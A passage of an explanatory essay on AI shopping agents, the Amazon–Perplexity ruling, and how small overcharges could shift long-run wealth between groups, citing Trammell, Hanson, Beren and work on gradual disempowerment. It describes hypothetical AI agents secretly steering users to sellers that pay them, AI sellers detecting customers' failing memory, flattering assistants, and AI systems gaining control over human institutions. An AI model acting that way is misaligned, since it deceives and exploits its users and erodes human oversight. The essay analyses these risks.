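The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under American hacking law. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions about where to click, but Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. It also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted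 in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and on 10 September the court refused.

The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims, and sent the case back to the lower court. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service. The court's reasoning might not protect an agent that runs on its maker's servers and connects to a shop from there.

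Amazon was still blocking other companies' AI agents on 3 December (International Business Times, 2026, *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents*). In September it had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, saying that Meta had given it no notice (James, 2026, *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience*). Shopify, which provides software for online shops, welcomed Muse (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). Walmart admits approved agents within limits that customers set.

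Amazon has called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", and a shop may have good reasons not to let unfamiliar software place orders from customers' accounts. But it also has commercial reasons. Amazon has its own shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, and Perplexity argued in court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and show people advertisements, according to Law360.

Fully rational buyers would wonder what a shop had to hide from their agents, but the earlier experiments on disclosure suggest that many real buyers would not.

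### Agents that platforms supply

If shops admit only their own agents, buyers get help from a system that earns money for the seller. Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, told investors in April that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't, according to The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*. Sparky may not have caused the extra spending, since people planning a large shop may be more likely to ask for help. But Walmart presented the figure to investors as a success, and a customer who wanted to save money would judge an assistant differently.

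A platform's assistant can still be good for buyers. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models an assistant that shortlists products from the whole market, including ones the platform doesn't sell. The assistant can help both buyers and the platform, or help one at the other's expense, depending partly on which products the platform sells. Even when buyers gain on average, some of them lose.

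Independent agents may not be loyal either if sellers can pay them. Suppose most sellers charge a headline price of 95, which they can't lower, plus a hidden fee of 40, while an honest seller charges 100. A loyal agent sends its user to the honest seller and saves them 35. But the other sellers make a profit of 35 on each naive customer, so they could pay an agent almost that much to send the user to them instead.

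The user may well prefer the agent that takes the commission. If a loyal agent recommends a product at 100 and the other finds it for 95 plus a hidden fee, the loyal agent looks worse to a naive buyer. It can explain the hidden fee, but the explanation works only if the user reads and believes it. People in Project Deal failed to notice weak bargaining, which suggests that users would not easily detect disloyalty from the results either.

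Sally Hubbard argues in a report presented in Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* that policymakers should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent is working for a company. Telling users would probably achieve less than requiring agents to work for them. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, a warning and clear labels did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book.

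## From overcharges to long-run shares of wealth

Few people go broke because their agent bargained badly or took a seller's commission. But a person who is overcharged also loses the returns that money would have earned, and someone else gets them instead. Over several decades, small yearly losses could change which groups own most of the wealth.

### How fast a share shrinks

The *leakage rate*, λ, is the share of a group's wealth lost each year to overcharges. Suppose all wealth grows at the same rate r after people have paid for what they consume, and the group's losses go to everybody else. The group's wealth then grows at r − λ. Total wealth still grows at r, because the overcharges only move money around. A group that starts with a share s₀ of all wealth therefore has a share of

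s₀·e^(−λt)

after t years. The share halves every 0.693/λ years, whatever r is. The table follows a group that starts with half of all wealth:

| Leakage rate λ | Years until the share halves | Share after 30 years | Share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 347 | 47% | 41% |
| 1% | 69 | 37% | 18% |
| 3% | 23 | 20% | 2% |

The group can get richer while its share of wealth shrinks. If r is 5% and λ is 1%, the group has 16 times its original wealth after 69 years, but total wealth is 32 times what it was.

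A group's share of wealth shrinks more slowly if part of the overcharge is wasted. Suppose a group with half of all wealth loses 1% of its wealth a year and nobody gains it. The group becomes just as much poorer as it would if others gained the money, but its share initially falls by only 0.5% a year because everyone else's wealth hasn't risen.

Wages slow the process too. Suppose the group saves enough from its wages to add 1% to total wealth each year, and nobody else saves from wages. Instead of falling towards zero, the group's share settles at 50% if the leakage rate is 1%, and at 25% if it is 3%. This protection would end if AI made the group's labour worthless.

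### Spending and saving

A person who lives on investments might spend 4% of their wealth each year. If sellers overcharge them by 5% on everything they buy, they lose 0.05 × 4% = 0.2% of their wealth a year. A 1% annual fee on their investments costs them five times as much. For this person, a buyer agent that finds a fund with fees half a percentage point lower saves more than one that gets 10% off every purchase.

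Spending is larger relative to wealth for people with few savings. Someone whose savings equal one year's spending loses 5% of their wealth to the same 5% overcharge, though they would probably pay it out of wages. These losses can hurt, but they barely change how total wealth is divided because people with few savings own so little of it.

An overcharge on spending reduces a buyer's wealth only if they keep consuming as much as before. Someone who notices they are short of money may buy less, which protects their savings but lowers their standard of living. Investors are not billed for charges that a fund deducts from its own assets, so these charges are less likely to make them buy less.

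The Mexican pension accounts described earlier lost money much faster than 1% a year. Fees left a typical worker with about a quarter less after five years, which is equivalent to a leakage rate of almost 6%. At that rate, a share would halve in 12 years. (If some of the fees were one-off charges on deposits, the yearly rate would fall the longer the money stayed in the account.)

In all these calculations, λ should include only the money that buyers don't get back. When competition returns hidden fees to buyers through lower headline prices, buyers as a group lose much less than they pay in fees.

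### Owning the sellers

Buyers who own shares in the sellers get some of the money back as profit. If a group owns a share θ of the sellers, its net loss is

λ(1 − θ)

When λ is 1% and θ is 40%, the group loses 0.6% a year, and its share of wealth halves in 116 years instead of 69.

If everybody held the same mix of investments, a group would own the same share of the sellers as of all wealth. With λ at 1%, a group with 90% of the wealth would then lose 0.1% a year at first, and the loss rate would rise as its share of the sellers fell. Its share of wealth would take 220 years to fall from 90% to 50%, compared with 59 years if it owned none of the sellers.

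In practice, most people own a smaller share of the sellers than of total wealth. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, reports that 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022. As a group, their θ is close to zero. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.75 for American wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock.

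Young companies can be even harder to invest in. Private firms, which are open mostly to founders, staff and large investors, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. If the most profitable AI sellers stay private, ordinary savers will recover little of what they overpay.

### Do markets ruin people who forecast badly?

So far, λ has been an assumption. Research on *market selection* examines whether traders with wrong beliefs lose their wealth to those with accurate ones, and it derives something like λ from people's mistakes.

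Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and people can bet on the weather at fair odds. An investor who knows this has no reason to bet. Another wrongly thinks that 60% of years are wet, so they put 60% of their wealth on wet and 40% on dry. Given their belief, this is the best plan for someone who cares about percentage changes in wealth. The winning bet returns twice the stake, so their wealth rises by 20% in a wet year and falls by 20% in a dry one. After one of each, they have 96% of what they started with.

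| Believed chance of a wet year | Wealth left after one wet and one dry year | Loss per year | Years until wealth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 99.96% | 0.02% | about 3,500 |
| 55% | 99% | 0.5% | 138 |
| 60% | 96% | 2% | 34 |
| 70% | 84% | 8.7% | 8 |

Doubling an investor's error roughly quadruples the loss. Investors with large errors lose most of their wealth within a lifetime, while those who are nearly right could keep investing for centuries.

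In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) proved a general version of this result. Among people who are equally patient and decide for themselves how much to save, those who make inaccurate predictions are eventually driven out of the market. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed that when people can trade on every possible event, only their patience and beliefs determine who survives in the market.

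A patient investor can therefore make up for a mistaken belief by spending less. If the accurate investor spends 5% of their wealth each year and the one who believes that 60% of years are wet spends only 2%, the mistaken investor's wealth grows about 1% a year faster, and they eventually own almost everything.

Blume and Easley also found that the result can fail when markets are incomplete, meaning that people can't trade on some events. In the example, if nobody offers bets on the weather, the mistaken investor loses nothing. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) makes a related argument that restrictions such as borrowing limits or transaction costs may be worthwhile in some circumstances when people disagree. An AI seller that could quickly write a bet on anything a customer was wrong about would make markets more complete.

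### How people with wrong beliefs can survive

The early proofs assume that one number determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how willing they are to postpone spending. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) allows the two to differ. People with less accurate beliefs can then keep some of the wealth indefinitely, or even end up with nearly all of it. This happens across a broad range of plausible assumptions in which people dislike risk more than their willingness to postpone spending would imply in the early proofs.

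Suppose shares return 7% a year on average and bonds 2%. A cautious investor who splits their money equally averages 4.5%, while one who is too optimistic and buys only shares averages 7%. The optimist takes more risk than they realise, but may still end up richer. If they also save more because they expect high returns, they gain further on the cautious investor. These gains can outweigh what they lose on bad bets.

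Even if the optimist keeps their wealth, the mistake still hurts them, because they would have preferred to take less risk if they had known the truth.

Overlooking a hidden fee has fewer offsetting benefits than being optimistic about shares. Someone who overlooks a 1% yearly fee thinks their savings earn 5% when they earn 4%. They may save more as a result, but they earn no extra return for bearing risk. To keep up with investors who avoid the fee, they would have to consume less than those investors each year.

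The original proofs also assume that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, according to QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on Borovička's paper. This makes them a doubtful guide to an economy growing very quickly because of AI.

### What less skilled investors lose

In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009) used the trading history of every investor in Taiwan. Trading cost individuals as a group 3.8 percentage points of return a year, a loss equal to 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product. Institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year.

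Almost all of the individuals' losses came from aggressive orders, in which a trader accepts the current price instead of naming one and waiting. Better-informed traders can use these orders to sell individuals something overpriced.

A loss of 3.8% a year would halve a group's share of wealth in 18 years if it applied to everything they owned. For most households the effect is smaller, because the loss applies only to the money they keep in stocks. If a household keeps a fifth of its wealth in stocks, trading costs it 0.76% of its wealth a year, and its share of wealth halves in 91 years. New savings from wages can also replace what people lose. Some of the loss goes to brokers and the tax authority rather than to better traders.

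The ownership correction is at most partial here, because half of the institutions' profits went to foreign institutions, according to *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*, the University of California, Davis's account of the study. Taiwanese savers who owned shares in the local institutions could have recovered only part of the other half.

Individuals could have avoided these losses simply by buying diversified, low-cost funds and holding them, as Barber advises long-term savers to do. This takes no skill at predicting prices, and a fee of 0.1% a year would take almost 700 years to halve a saver's share. A strong reasoner can take money from a weak one only when the weak one trades. Similarly, the investor in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment could always keep their money.

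In India, the gap between investors comes instead from differences in diversification. Campbell, Ramadorai and Ranish (2019), in *Do the Rich Get Richer in the Stock Market?*, found that stock wealth became more unequal among individual investors mainly because their returns differed. Large accounts' returns compounded faster because they were better diversified, although their simple average returns were no higher than those of small accounts.

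Suppose one account gains 10% every year, and another alternates between gaining 50% and losing 30%. Both average 10% a year, but after two years the first has grown by 21% and the second by 5%. The weather bets reduced wealth in the same way, since a gain of 20% and a loss of 20% average out to zero but leave the investor 4% poorer.

Poor diversification can make small investors unequal without moving wealth from them to large investors. If a thousand small investors each buy a different share, a few will end up with most of the group's wealth because some shares do much better than others, even though the group as a whole may earn as much as the large investors. The Indian data are therefore good evidence that inexperienced investors end up unequal, but weaker evidence that skilled investors take their money.

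Fagereng and co-authors (2020) found in Norwegian tax records that some people persistently earn higher returns than others and that returns tend to rise with wealth. Skill is only one possible reason. Trammell, following the economist Thomas Piketty, points to American university endowments, where the largest funds earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Piketty attributes this to large funds' ability to hire better managers and access more kinds of investment.

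A person's leakage rate can also change as they age. Suppose a saver loses 0.2% a year for 40 years, and then 3% a year for 10 years after their memory begins to fail. They end up with 68% of what they would have had without any losses, and most of the shortfall comes from the last decade. If the rate had stayed at 0.2%, they would have ended up with 90%. An AI seller that could recognise failing memory from the way a customer talks would have a reason to look for it.

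### From most people to the owners of AI sellers

People who worry about AI and wealth often confuse two predictions. One is that most people will lose wealth to the humans who own AI companies. The other is that humans will lose wealth to AI systems that own property themselves.

The first prediction requires only profitable AI sellers and concentrated ownership, both possible under existing law. It involves no loss to humanity as a whole, because if humans own every seller, θ for humanity is 1 and λ(1 − θ) is zero, however badly the sellers treat their customers. The second prediction requires AI systems to keep what they earn, or at least to spend it on ends that no human chose.

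Trammell's essay makes the first prediction without relying on overcharges. He argues that capital currently needs workers to operate it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, the return on it falls and wages rise. Once robots can do all the work, more capital no longer raises wages, and almost all income goes to the people who own the machines.

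If everyone's wealth were in the same investments, the Gini coefficient for American income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. But the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house gains little value from automation.

Trammell expects AI to remove one source of inequality, because everyone with the same budget could buy equally good investment advice. But rich people would still save more and have access to better investments. If their wealth grows by 6% a year and everyone else's by 5%, everyone else's share shrinks almost as fast as it would with a leakage rate of 1%, even if nobody is overcharged. Preventing overcharges would therefore slow the concentration of wealth but might not stop it.

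In the long run, most wealth would belong to people who started out rich, saved a lot and followed something like the *Kelly rule*, which means investing to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. The investor who knew the true odds of rain followed this rule by not betting.

Trammell's main remedy is a progressive tax on capital. A simpler flat tax shows how redistribution could offset leakage. Suppose a group makes up 90% of the population and loses 1% of its wealth a year to the rest. If the government also takes 1% of everyone's wealth each year and divides it equally, the group's share settles at 45% instead of falling towards zero. With a 3% tax, it settles at 68%.

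Governments may struggle to collect such a tax, because capital moves where taxes are lowest. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. At a 100% return, which Trammell uses to illustrate a fully automated economy, this takes less than a year.

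### Could people live on their capital?

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people could live safely alongside AI systems far more capable than themselves. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree needs the locals to respect property rights, but doesn't need to share their values or have skills they want.

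Hanson's argument depends on robots settling disputes with humans under the same law they use among themselves. Robots that ignored human property would then weaken the rules protecting their own. In a later talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he makes a similar point about today's retirees. They produce little and could not defend themselves, but younger people don't take their property, because both groups rely on the same institutions.

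In the talk's scenario, computer copies of human brains do nearly all the work. Humans start out owning all the capital, and their wealth grows very fast. According to an Econlib post restating Hanson's view, humans could live well even if competition cut all wages to subsistence level, because they would own land, capital and large numbers of robots. The machines would have only their labour to sell.

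Two details in the talk make the prospect less comforting. Many people own little besides their ability to work, so they would have to acquire enough assets beforehand. Hanson also expects this era to last only a year or two, and he doesn't know what would follow.

If the economy grew a thousandfold while humans' share of wealth fell from 100% to 5%, people would still be 50 times richer on average. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a description of the best case as "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway".

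This comfort depends on what people want to buy. If AI systems need the same energy and land that people do, they could bid up the price. People who are 50 times richer can afford only half as much energy if its price rises 100-fold.

### How humans' share could leak away

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares humans to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they lost their dominance, in many countries without violence. New wealth came from factories and railways, and most of it went to newcomers.

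Beren thinks it would have been harder than it sounds for an aristocrat to sell land and buy a share of every factory, because most growth comes from firms that are not yet on any stock exchange. Even today, nobody can buy a stake in every start-up. A fund that holds all of today's large companies will miss much of the growth if the next large companies are new ones.

Beren's other main argument reverses the usual problem in this literature by making humans the sellers, who would supply capital to AI businesses that know more about their own prospects than investors do. Suppose an AI business can earn 8% a year on borrowed money, but investors can't tell which businesses can do this and charge all of them 5%. The business keeps the other 3%. If businesses like this used all human capital and reinvested what they kept, humans' share of wealth would halve in about 23 years.

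That much leakage requires AI businesses to have something scarce. If thousands of them could all earn 8%, they would compete for capital until investors received nearly 8%. Beren's case is strongest for businesses whose prospects outsiders can't judge, since investors would not know which ones to compete for.

Beren argues that even a 1% leak will eventually leave the original owners with almost nothing. How soon depends on what the 1% is a percentage of. If owners lose 1% of their whole wealth every year, their share halves in 69 years. If they lose only 1% of each year's new wealth, their share takes far longer to halve:

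| Part of the owners' new wealth that goes to newcomers | Times the economy must double before their share halves | Years at 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | about 1,390 |
| 10% | 10 | 139 |
| 50% | 2 | 28 |

Beren thinks that existing owners probably receive less than half of new value even today, which would put humans near the bottom row. But the newcomers who receive the rest today are human entrepreneurs, who keep what they build. Trammell points out that if the entrepreneurs are AI systems, somebody will own them. Past turnover among rich humans is therefore a poor guide to how much wealth AI systems would get. Faster growth would reduce the number of years in the last column, but not the number of doublings.

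The aristocratic analogy is also unclear. In the LessWrong discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one reader objects that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replies that people notice only the families that survived, and names the French monarchy and the Qing dynasty as examples that did not. Many of these families lost their property through conquest, revolution or land reform. Their history is better evidence that owners need political protection than that markets slowly take everything from them.

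### Owning wealth without controlling it

Another reader in that discussion points out that the existing system doesn't recognise AI property rights. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that there is no competitive reason to introduce them, because an owner can keep up with rivals by letting AI systems run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the copies, and governments could tax whatever was left.

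Beren agrees that there is little direct economic incentive to create fully independent AI agents. He expects them to come from mistakes, hostile humans or a gradual increase in autonomy.

But humans might legally own everything while AI systems decided how to use it. Beren notes that a company's managers usually have much more control over it than its shareholders, who know less about the business and have other investments to think about. The gap in control would be much wider if AI systems ran companies that no shareholder could understand.

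*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a broader argument of this kind. As summarized in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI systems become more capable than human experts in many connected areas, and people slowly lose influence over the institutions they depend on. These institutions gradually stop serving human interests, and the change is effectively irreversible. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. For example, a government that gets its revenue from machines has less reason to care about citizens whose work it no longer needs.

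This is the most serious challenge to Hanson, because the safety of property depends on the institutions that protect it. People who live on capital need courts and tax authorities to keep treating them well after they have stopped being useful.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If the leaders of a few governments and AI companies had truthful AI advisers, they would see it coming, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. On this view, well-behaved AI would more likely lead to extreme concentration of power among humans, which is closer to the first prediction about wealth than the second. The essay finds the loss of all human control more plausible if AI systems are somewhat unreliable without being openly hostile. People might then prefer flattering assistants to truthful ones and come to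 accept AI systems spending part of the economy's output on their own ends.

Good AI advisers could also protect human wealth more directly. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses the assumption that for any strategy an unfriendly AI could use to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources could use an equivalent one. If this is true, humans who start with 99% of the wealth could expect to keep about 99%. In the comments, Wei Dai objects that an AI that respects its user's wishes must also respect the user's mistakes, which unfriendly AI systems would exploit. Christiano also worries about people handing their resources to an AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

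The borrower who told an agent to pay on time, then told it to defer, had the same problem on a smaller scale. A very capable adviser could protect an owner's wealth from every outside seller and still have to follow the owner's instruction to give it away. The owner could guard against this by putting the wealth in a trust that prevents anyone from spending it quickly. Trammell expects such trusts to become more common, but the owner would have to set one up before meeting the seller who could talk them out of it.
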